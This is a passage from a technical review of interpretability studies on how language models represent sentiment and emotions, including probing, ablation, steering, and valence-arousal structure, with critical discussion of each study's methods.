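| Qwen3-8B | Emotional passages | 87.61% | 50.46% | 99% |

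Removing the direction from Llama-3-8B-Instruct hurts sentiment classification only slightly, but the direction does detect sentiment there. At one layer it separated positive from negative sentences with an AUC of 0.772, against 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. The model evidently has other ways to classify sentiment. Radwan also found that adding the direction could steer Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen models, even though Qwen3-8B depends heavily on it to classify sentiment.

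Random directions are a weak control for these experiments because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for a tiny part of an activation, so removing it changes almost nothing. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this in two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They removed a seven-dimensional subspace spanned by directions for eight emotions. This subspace contained between 41% and 67% of the squared length of the models' sentiment directions, compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces of the same size.

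Removing the whole emotion subspace lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one, while removing random subspaces lowered it by 0.8 and 0.5 points. But the emotion subspace accounted for 4.66% of the squared length of the smaller model's activations and 8.10% of the larger model's, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random subspaces. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction of the emotion component, chosen so that both interventions changed the activations by the same amount. Removing this fraction lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random subspaces did. On film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

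The squared size of a change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the matched test removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one to equal the change from removing random subspaces. It shows that, at least on tweets, these directions matter more than random ones for a change of equal size. The unmatched losses are a better guide to how much the models rely on the whole component, which the matched test does not measure.

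### Storage at commas and names

A model gets the sentiment of a review from its adjectives but uses it later, at the token where it predicts the next word. Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads carry this information there directly from the adjectives, but that models also gather sentiment at tokens in between that have no sentiment of their own, which the paper calls the summarization motif.

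"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" identifies nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that handle the templated reviews. Some carry sentiment from the adjective and the verb directly to the end of the prompt. Others copy it to the word "movie" in "This movie is", and a third group carries it from there to the final token. Patching these heads at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3% of the outputs, while patching everything at those positions reversed 97%. The direction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what the heads carry.

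A harder task shows why such storage might be useful. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a grand gala. Each story breaks off at a sentence such as "John feels very", and the model must keep track of who likes what to choose between words such as "excited" and "nervous". Attention heads moved information from the comma after "John hates parties" to the second mention of John's name and to "feels". Later heads moved it from those two tokens to the end of the prompt.

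They patched the comma and the phrase before it separately to compare them, using stories in which the two people's preferences were reversed. They also froze the attention patterns, because the heads might otherwise have attended to the commas less after patching.

| Part of the story patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma only | −38% |
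| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words that express the preference. Punctuation also mattered more when more text followed the preference. Tigges and colleagues tested this with full stops by inserting irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the preference phrases. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18, and 1.15 with 22.

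The same pattern appeared in real reviews. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, Pythia-2.8b's accuracy on the SST reviews fell by 18 percentage points, which is 36% of the 50 points above chance and nearly half of the 38-point loss from removing the direction everywhere. The logit difference, however, fell by 18%, only a quarter of the 71% reduction from removing it everywhere. Accuracy changes only when the preferred label changes, so small shifts can lower it substantially in reviews where the model's preference was weak.

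In a further test, they replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 points and the logit difference by 17%, nearly the same drops as before. Almost all the information at the commas that helped with this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

Storing information at punctuation may be less common in other model families. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) examined full stops and question marks in a question-answering task. In the later layers of GPT-2, punctuation was both sufficient and necessary: performance remained high when the researchers set almost all other tokens to zero and collapsed when they set the punctuation to zero. In a DeepSeek model, this was true only in the first layer. In a Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but was not both sufficient and necessary in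 any layer. The task did not involve sentiment, but these differences are a reason not to assume that every model stores sentiment at commas as Pythia does.

### One direction or several

Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific ones, and they suspect it could be split further. When they let DAS search for a plane or a three-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction, the fit to the template improved, but patching reversed fewer outputs on real reviews (53.5% with one dimension, 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three). This is only weak evidence for a single direction, because the templated reviews all have the same style and subject, so the search could not have found directions that distinguish, for example, formal praise from casual praise.

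What counts as one direction is also somewhat ambiguous. Tigges and colleagues found a direction for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. The same plane can be described by one direction for sentiment and one for emotional loading, or by separate directions for positive and negative, and we cannot tell from the data which description is right.

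On either description, neutral words do not lie halfway between positive and negative ones, because they lack the x component. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, found this kind of arrangement in a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison and does not generate text. The averages for positive, neutral and negative sentences formed a triangle, and literary texts spread out along a curve. Scores along a single direction still correlated with human ratings at 0.64–0.70 in three collections: literary texts in Danish and English from as early as 1798, Facebook posts, and a mixture of genres including letters and news. Applying the direction from one collection to another lowered the correlation by at most 0.04. A single direction is therefore useful for ranking texts from negative to positive, but it identifies neutral texts poorly.

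In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether tone and audience change how a model represents sentiment. They used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each version had eight variants, four for different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 3,536 texts. They recorded the activations of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-IT.

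For each event and style, they subtracted the activation for the negative text from the activation for the positive one:

Δ = h(positive) − h(negative)

They averaged these differences over 155 events and scaled the result to length 1 to get a shared sentiment direction, B. For 33 other events, they calculated the part of each difference that B leaves unexplained:

R = Δ − (Δ · B) B

The average differences for the new events were closely aligned with B, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. But B accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, leaving a remainder R that was 83–91% as long as the original difference.

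These two findings are compatible because averaging cancels whatever varies from text to text. Suppose one event gives the difference (3,5) and another gives (3,−5). Their average is (3,0), so B is (1,0) and matches the average's direction exactly. But B explains only 26% (9/34) of the squared length of each difference, and what remains after removing B is still 86% (5/√34) as long as the original. High agreement between averages therefore doesn't show that a single direction describes individual texts.

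Much of the remainder could reflect the wording of each sentence. To test whether any of it depended on style, Du and colleagues averaged the remainders for each tone and each audience, then matched every remainder from a new event to the nearest average. They repeated the test with the style labels shuffled within each event. Accuracy with the real labels exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11–36 percentage points for tone and 5–33 points for audience. The difference between a positive and a negative text therefore varies systematically with style. Two dimensions captured at least 90% of the variation among the four tone averages, and two did the same for the four audience averages.

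Vocabulary may account for some of this structure. In one pair, the formal text describes a notification as "inadequately communicated", while the casual one refers to "a confusing message". Formal and casual texts use different words for praise and blame, so the differences between their activations would vary with tone even if the model represented sentiment the same way in both. A classifier based only on word counts would be a useful comparison.

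Removing the style-related subspace from the recorded differences reduced the measures of style to 46–64% of their original strength, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect. Because this intervention changed stored vectors after the models had run, it confirms that the subspace holds the style information but cannot show whether the models use it.

Du and colleagues asked Llama for a sentence in one tone and, while it was generating the text, added a vector for another tone to its activations, after removing the part of that vector along B. A GPT-4o judge preferred the steered sentence as an example of the new tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons with unsteered text and other controls. Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 kept the positive or negative outcome the prompt requested. This is good evidence that tone can change while sentiment stays the same. However, Du and colleagues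 calculated the tone vectors by averaging over positive and negative texts, which cancels any difference in how a tone expresses praise and blame. The experiment therefore did not test whether Llama uses the tone-dependent part of its sentiment representation.

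## Which emotion a text expresses

Fear, anger and sadness are all negative, so a sentiment score cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart takes more than one direction. Di Palma and colleagues probed the same models for sentiment and for emotion and got quite different results.

### The same models on two tasks

The study used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The sentiment data came from IMDB, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, three collections of film reviews labeled positive or negative. The emotion data were tweets labeled joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise, with 6,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

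At each layer, Di Palma and colleagues tried twelve classifiers on the residual stream. Two were linear: logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The others included decision trees and small neural networks. They also tried six ways of pooling, which means reducing the activations of all the tokens in a text to one list of numbers:

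- keeping only the last token's activation
- averaging each coordinate over all tokens
- taking each coordinate's largest value
- taking each coordinate's smallest value
- joining the averages, largest values and smallest values into a list three times as long
- taking a weighted average that favours tokens with high average values

The table gives the best results for the 8B model, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0.

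| Dataset | Best accuracy, any pooling | Layer | Best accuracy, last token | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.1% | 3 | 95.3% | 14 |
| IMDB | 95.8% | 4 | 92.7% | 11 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 92.0% | 9 and 14 | 91.8% | 14 |
| Tweets, six emotions | 86.9% | 0 | 68.9% | 4 |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that sentiment is most detectable in the middle layers. That holds for the last token, but with pooling, layer 3 did as well as layer 14 on SST-2, to within one review out of 1,821.

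The 32 layers, twelve classifiers and six kinds of pooling give 2,304 combinations for each dataset. The study had only a training set and a test set, so the best figures are probably partly due to luck. For an accuracy of 87% on 2,000 tweets, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. Even if all 2,304 combinations were equally good and made independent errors, the luckiest would gain less than 3 points. Luck therefore can't explain the 18-point gap between pooled tokens and the last token on emotion.

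The 1B model also allows a comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, using the best probe for each.

| Dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.08% | 94.50% |
| IMDB | 94.45% | 94.00% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 89.12% | 89.40% |
| Tweets, six emotions | 80.15% | 78.80% |

The base model scored higher than the instruction-tuned model on two datasets and lower on the other two, always by less than 1.5 points. At this size, instruction tuning evidently wasn't needed to make sentiment or emotion decodable. But Di Palma and colleagues did not compare either version with an untrained model or a bag-of-words classifier, so we can't tell from these figures how much pretraining added to the information already present in the words.

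### What a probe can read in the first layer

That missing comparison matters most for the emotion result, because the best probe of the 8B model used layer 0, which is the output of the first layer. At that point the model has mixed information between tokens only once. We can tell this from the smaller classifiers that Di Palma and colleagues built by discarding every layer above the best one. The emotion classifier had 743 million parameters, of which the embedding lookup table accounts for 525 million and a single layer for the other 218 million.

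At that stage, pooling works rather like listing the words in a tweet. If one coordinate is high for "terrified" and low for most other words, its largest value across the tweet will be high whenever "terrified" appears, and a linear probe can use that to predict fear. The last token's activation doesn't contain information about the earlier words until attention heads have moved it there.

The results for different model sizes fit this explanation. With pooling, accuracy on emotion rose from 78.8% in the 1B model to 82.2% in the 3B and 86.9% in the 8B. Accuracy from the last token stayed between 68% and 70%, but it should have risen too if the gain came from larger models representing emotion better. The joined lists are longer in larger models, with 6,144 numbers in the 1B and 12,288 in the 8B, so they may preserve more detail about which words occurred.

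The labels also favour tweets with emotional vocabulary. They come from a method in *CARER* (Saravia, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which collected tweets for eight emotions and labelled each one by its final hashtag rather than by human judgement. For example, #depressed meant sadness and #fun meant joy. A placeholder replaced each of the 339 hashtags to keep the label out of the text, but someone who ends a tweet with #worried may well have used a similar word earlier in it.

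Saravia and colleagues also tested word-based classifiers on such labels. A bag-of-words classifier had an average F1 score of 0.57. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) A version that used short word sequences and gave more weight to distinctive ones reached 0.63, and their own method, based on word patterns, reached 0.79. Simple vocabulary therefore predicts many of the labels, though these scores aren't directly comparable with the 86.9%. The original eight emotions included trust and anticipation but not love, and the six-label version came later.

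Hashtag labels also complicate the study's comparison between the probe and the model's own answers. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the 8B model to name the emotion in a tweet, it was right 44.6% of the time without examples, 33.4% with six examples, and 56.1% when told to reason first. The probe reached 86.9%, and they take the gap as evidence that emotion is easier to detect inside the model than in its answers. But the probe had learned from 6,000 tweets which texts go with which hashtags, while the model was answering what emotion the tweet seems to express.

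### Emotion without emotion words

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, directly tested the effect of removing emotion words. They used crowd-enVENT, a collection of people's descriptions of events that made them feel a particular emotion, which includes a version with explicit emotion words masked. They fitted logistic regressions to the model's representation of the last token to classify six emotions in equal numbers, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Masking lowered the best accuracy from 82% to 75% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 80% to 70% in the 1B model. Most of the signal therefore came from the rest of the description.

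For *Whether, Not Which*, the clinical psychologist Keeman (2026) wrote 96 vignettes that express eight emotions without emotion words, with each emotion spread over three topics. One conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate, a photograph and an urn. Another 96 texts on the same topics were neutral. Probes separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones with an AUC of 1.00 within the first six layers of three base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

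Emotional vignettes might be more vivid than neutral ones, so a probe could be detecting vividness instead of emotion. To check, Keeman tested a fitted probe on 24 detailed but neutral narratives. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. The check for leftover emotion words was weaker because it used fixed lists of 20–25 words per emotion, which would miss a word like "urn" that suggests grief. A bag-of-words classifier fitted to the vignettes would show how well their words alone predict emotion.

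Identifying the particular emotion was harder. Every model had an AUC of at least 0.999 on the eight-way task when the texts contained emotion words. The table shows the results for texts without these words.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.989 | 0.987 |

The base models did slightly better at each size, which is further evidence that a model can distinguish emotions before instruction tuning. Probes trained on texts with emotion words also worked on the vignettes, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.94. This transfer is more convincing than the near-perfect scores within one set. However, each combination of emotion and topic had only four vignettes. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a follow-up with a larger set, describes this as too few for finer comparisons.

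Keeman also tried to show that models use the signal, by patching activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes. The main result is weak evidence of this because it rests on 17 pairs and the paper defines success inconsistently, in one place as a shift towards the emotion of the source text and in another as a correct reading of the target text.

Maheswaran and Desarkar tested whether a single direction for each emotion transfers between collections of texts. To find each direction, they paired texts expressing the emotion with texts expressing other emotions and applied PCA to the differences between their activations. A direction ranks a pair correctly if the text expressing its emotion scores higher. They computed one set of directions from scenarios that a language model had written to evoke emotions without naming them, then applied these to other collections.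 The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer for each emotion.

| Emotion | Personal events, emotion words masked | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Disgust | 93.5% | – |
| Fear | 96.5% | 77.5% |
| Happiness | 95.0% | 75.5% |
| Sadness | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| Surprise | 86.5% | 76.0% |

A perfect sentiment score is a better baseline than guessing, which would be right half the time. It would rank an angry text correctly against every positive one and be right half the time, by chance, against the other negative ones. Among the personal events, where three of the other five emotions are negative, it would be right at most 70% of the time. The directions did far better, so they must encode more than sentiment. Among the tweets, positive emotions are more common. If the pairs reflect this, sentiment alone could reach about 76% for anger and fear and 82% for sadness.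 Only the anger direction scored clearly higher than that.

The scenario directions did at least as well on tweets as directions computed from the tweets themselves, except on anger, where they did half a point worse. The tweets' own directions had an advantage in this comparison, because Maheswaran and Desarkar tested them on new pairings of their training texts.

### Where the signal sits

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, also used crowd-enVENT, with all 13 of its labels, including trust. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two solved examples, such as "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness", and then an event for the model to label. The models matched the writer's own label at least about 40% of the time, compared with about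 50% for human readers and about 7% for random guessing.

Tak and colleagues kept only the events that a model labelled correctly, at least 2,700 for each model. This ensures that the model could do the task, but it also means that the writer's emotion always matches the model's answer. A probe that predicts the label from the last token might therefore be detecting either the emotion in the text or the word the model is about to produce.

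In all ten models, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. A small neural network did considerably better than a linear probe in the early layers, so some of the information there is not linearly decodable.

To find where models use this information, Tak and colleagues patched the last token's activation from one event into a run on an event with a different emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the residual stream had no effect in the early layers but usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 onwards. This is expected in the last layers, where the activation already contains the answer. Patching just the output of the attention heads worked only around layers 9–11, which suggests that heads in those layers bring emotional information from the text to the last token. As a control, the researchers asked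 the model for the first word of each text instead, and the final layers then mattered most.

Maheswaran and Desarkar found that, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, only patching the residual stream transferred emotions reliably. Patching the attention or MLP outputs rarely worked, even across five layers at once. This makes the role of the middle attention layers less certain than the first study suggests.

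They also investigated why Di Palma and colleagues found emotion in early layers and Tak and colleagues in middle ones. They suspected that the prompts caused the difference, since one study gave the model only the text and the other asked for the emotion. To test this, they probed the last token of the same tweets after different instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Instruction before the tweet | Best accuracy | Layers |
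|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 3–7 |
| Short question about the emotion | 81% | 25–27 |
| Longer wording of that question | 58% | 5–9 |
| Question with two solved examples | 78% | 24–26 |

Maheswaran and Desarkar argue that a model keeps emotional information in its later layers when predicting the next token requires it, and otherwise overwrites it. The first two rows fit this account, but the third does not, because the model also has to give the emotion under the longer instruction. Prompt length can't explain the difference either, since the prompt with examples is equally long. The prompt clearly affects the result, but I can't tell which of its features is responsible.

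Pooling explains the rest of the disagreement. Without an instruction, the last token was still most informative at layer 3 or later, so the layer 0 result depends on combining all the tokens. The choice of probe also matters. Di Palma and colleagues reached 68.9% from the last token with tuned classifiers, while Maheswaran and Desarkar reached 57% on the same data with a fixed logistic regression.

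### Appraisals

Emotion labels don't reveal how a model arrives at them. Appraisal theory, one account of how people's emotions arise, holds that an emotion comes from a person's evaluation of a situation and not from the situation itself (*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, 2025). Someone who loses a job may feel anger if they blame their manager and guilt if they blame themselves. Psychologists have proposed many such evaluations, or appraisals. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) uses 24 and cites earlier work in which predicting appraisals made emotion classifiers more accurate.

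The writers in crowd-enVENT rated their own appraisals of events from 1 to 5. For example, a housemate's knife attack was rated 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency, the degree to which someone else caused the event. Tak and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict some of these ratings, including pleasantness, other-agency and predictability, from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. The fit on new events was poor in the early layers, improved up to about layer 10 and then levelled off, as it had for emotions.

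The researchers then changed one appraisal at a time to see whether the model's answer changed. Because appraisals overlap, the researchers first removed from each appraisal's vector any part the other appraisal vectors could account for. If the vector for pleasantness is (2,1) and the one for other-agency is (0,1), this leaves (2,0) for pleasantness. Adding (2,0) to an activation raises its pleasantness score but doesn't affect its other-agency score. To steer the model, they added the remaining vector to strengthen an appraisal or subtracted it to weaken it. The table shows the results at layer 9 and the layers just after it.

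| Change | Emotions that became more common |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| More other-agency | Anger |
| Less other-agency | Guilt |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | Pride, with no joy remaining |
| Less pleasant, more other-agency | Anger |
| Less pleasant, less other-agency | Guilt and fear, with no anger remaining |

The pleasantness results might show only that the model's sentiment was steered. The other-agency results are more interesting because anger and guilt are both negative and differ mainly in who is to blame. Increasing pleasantness in the early layers made joy and pride less common, and changes in the late layers had little effect.

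This is good evidence that the directions influence the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model evaluates agency and then infers the emotion. Writers who felt angry tended to give high ratings for other-agency, so a vector fitted to those ratings may partly encode the difference between anger and guilt, and adding it would then produce "anger" directly. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or may follow from them. Fitting the other-agency vector to angry events alone, which still differ in how much someone else was responsible, would help separate these possibilities. The interventions also used only one small model.

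### Scenarios that require reasoning

In most of these texts, the event itself suggests the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar also tested harder cases from EmoBench, a set of 200 scenarios that usually involve several people. The emotions may be mixed, change partway through, or depend on an unexpected outcome or a cultural value. The model picks one person's emotion from six options, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

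| Instruction-tuned model | Immediate answer | Answer after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 45.5% |

With 200 scenarios, each figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so only Llama 3.1 8B clearly benefited from reasoning. It changed 22% of its answers from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. Llama was also much less certain than Gemma 2 9B before reasoning, and both models were more likely to change their answer when they started out uncertain.

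Many of the errors seem to come from failing to work out what caused the emotion. When the prompt included the cause, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy after reasoning rose from 42.5% to 62%. Even when the prompt stated the correct emotion, the model's immediate answer was right only 81.5% of the time, so some errors come simply from failing to pick the stated option.

Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that models represent emotions but can't always reason with them. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they fitted the probes to easier texts and measured only the models' answers on EmoBench. If a probe could recover the right emotion from the activations in scenarios the model answers wrongly, the model would have the information without using it. Otherwise, the model may never have inferred the emotion.

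## How emotions are arranged, and whose emotion is represented

A model could have a separate direction for each emotion, or it could build all of these directions from a few shared dimensions. A probe that distinguishes anger from fear does not show which is true. It is also unclear whose emotion a probe detects in a conversation, where a customer may be furious, the assistant calm and the customer's child frightened.

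In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined how emotions are arranged and whose emotion is represented in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Outsiders cannot read that model's activations, so independent checks have to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### From stories to emotion vectors

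Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "smug". They computed a vector for each word in four steps:

1. They had Claude write one-paragraph stories about a character who feels the emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
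2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all 1,200 stories for that emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the style of short fiction.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions of variation with PCA, and removed these from each emotion vector. They removed as many directions as it took to account for 50% of the variance in the neutral dialogues.

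The last step reduces the influence of properties that vary in any text, emotional or not. The main findings also held without this step. Most of the results come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors could reflect its stock phrases as well as the emotions. The paper prints five sample stories for each of twelve emotions. In two of the "nervous" stories and one of the "guilty" stories, a character wipes sweaty palms on a pair of jeans. The researchers checked the content by reading ten stories for each of 30 emotions.

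Tests on other texts are therefore more informative. In a large collection of ordinary documents and conversations, each emotion's vector scored highest on passages that illustrated that emotion. Another test used the user message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that the score for "afraid" rose with the dose while the score for "calm" fell. A vector that captured only the gestures and phrases of frightened characters would not respond to the size of a dose.

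### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Excitement and serenity are both pleasant, but excitement has much higher arousal. In the circumplex model, emotions form a circle around the point where both scales are neutral.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied PCA to the 171 emotion vectors. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

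PCA did not use the ratings, so the method did not force this match. But the two components together explain only 41% of the variance. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so they lie close together on the plane, and much of the difference between them must be in the other 59%.

The researchers did not find the plane surprising and treated it as a sanity check on the vectors. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector for comparison with other texts, might show a similar structure if applied to the stories or even to the emotion words alone, but they did not test this. If they are right, the plane is better evidence of how people use emotion words than of how Claude processes emotion.

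They also sorted the vectors into ten clusters. The largest, with 41 words, combines fear with surprise and confusion, and another has 25 words for anger and hostility. A cluster of three words, "paranoid", "suspicious" and "vigilant", is the closest the list comes to trust. None of the 171 words is "trusting", "distrustful" or any other form of "trust". "Skeptical" is on the list, but its vector is in the anger cluster.

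This gap is notable because both crowd-enVENT and the original hashtag collection of Saravia and colleagues include trust as an emotion. The "suspicious" vector could not simply fill the gap, because it comes from stories about characters who feel suspicious, whereas perceived trustworthiness is about how a writer appears to a reader.

### The same plane in open-weight models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction in two smaller instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The original study had not released its code, so they rebuilt the method from the description. They used the same 171 emotions but only nine stories for each. Both models wrote a full set of stories, and both models read both sets, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the model from that of the text.

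Valence replicated well. The correlation between the first component and human valence ratings was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The comparison slightly favours the two smaller models, because their figures are the highest from 31 and 40 layers respectively, while Claude's comes from one layer.

The correlation with arousal was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories. Because Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, the difference cannot be explained by each model doing best on its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they did not analyse the texts to check.

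The two models also differed in which layers showed valence. In Apertus, the correlation between valence and the first component stayed near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16, depending on the stories, and with Apertus's stories it was near zero by layer 18. Gemma may still represent valence after that fall, because the overall pattern of similarities among the 171 vectors changed little between layers. Valence may have stopped being the largest source of variation and moved to the third or fourth component, where this correlation would not detect it.

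Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used Reddit comments written by people instead of generated stories. The comments came from GoEmotions, which has labels for 27 emotions and a neutral category. They computed a mean-difference vector for each emotion from the last-token activations, with the neutral comments as the baseline. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

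The researchers then asked the model itself to rate each of the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1. To find an axis for each property, they applied PCA to the emotion vectors and used penalised linear regression to find the combination of components that best matched the ratings. The first component alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. The combinations reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

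These two figures measure only how closely the regression fits the 27 pairs of ratings it was given. Using human ratings of the emotion words as targets worked just as well, giving correlations of 0.97 and 0.95.

Sun and colleagues also tested the axes on 44,728 English words with human ratings, which were not used in the regression. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer, so the valence axis explains about half of the variance in the human ratings and the arousal axis about 5%. The researchers attribute the low arousal correlation to the lack of context, because a word's arousal depends on the situation. But the human raters also judged the words without context, so this can't be the whole explanation. The change from complete comments to isolated words may have affected the arousal axis more than the valence axis.

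The table compares the correlations in the two replications with those for Claude.

| Model | How the researchers found the axes | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PCA, compared with human ratings of 45 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | PCA, compared with human ratings, best layer | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | PCA, compared with human ratings, best layer | 0.76 | 0.45 |
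| Llama 3.1 8B | Regression on the model's own ratings of 27 emotions | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same axes, compared with human ratings of 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Valence is strong in every row. Arousal is strong only in Claude and where researchers fitted an axis to it directly, so the evidence is much better for a valence direction than for a valence-arousal plane.

### A circle or a V

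Sun and colleagues report that the emotion vectors form a circle on their plane, as in the circumplex. They fitted a circle and divided the emotions' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio would be infinite for a perfect circle. At each model's best layer, it was 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B.

For comparison, points scattered evenly over a disc would give a ratio of about 2.8, because many of them lie far from the centre. The emotions in Qwen3-14B are therefore no more ring-shaped than an even scatter, while fewer of those in Llama seem to lie near the centre.

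*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found that representations of the same collection of comments formed a V, with neutral comments at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Some psychologists prefer this shape to the circle because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. The V also resembles the triangle that Lyngbaek and colleagues found for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

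Choi and Weber asked three models to name the emotion in each comment and kept the comments that a model labelled correctly. These made up 19.4% of comments for Gemma-2-9B, 13.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.3% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For every pair of emotions, they trained a logistic regression on the activations and used its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that were harder to tell apart counted as closer. They then drew a map on which the distances between emotions matched these accuracies as closely as possible.

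The researchers rotated and rescaled each layer's emotion map to match human ratings of valence and arousal as closely as possible, then repeated this 2,000 times with the emotion labels shuffled. The real map matched significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in Llama. Chance alone would produce a significant match in about one layer in twenty. The alignment is therefore real, but nearly half of Mistral's layers and more than half of Llama's showed no significant match.

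The circle and the V may differ because the two studies treated neutral texts differently. Choi and Weber included neutral as a category, and it forms the point of the V. Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral average from every emotion and did not plot neutral. Unlike Choi and Weber, they also fitted their axes to ratings. It isn't clear that either shape is a property of the models themselves.

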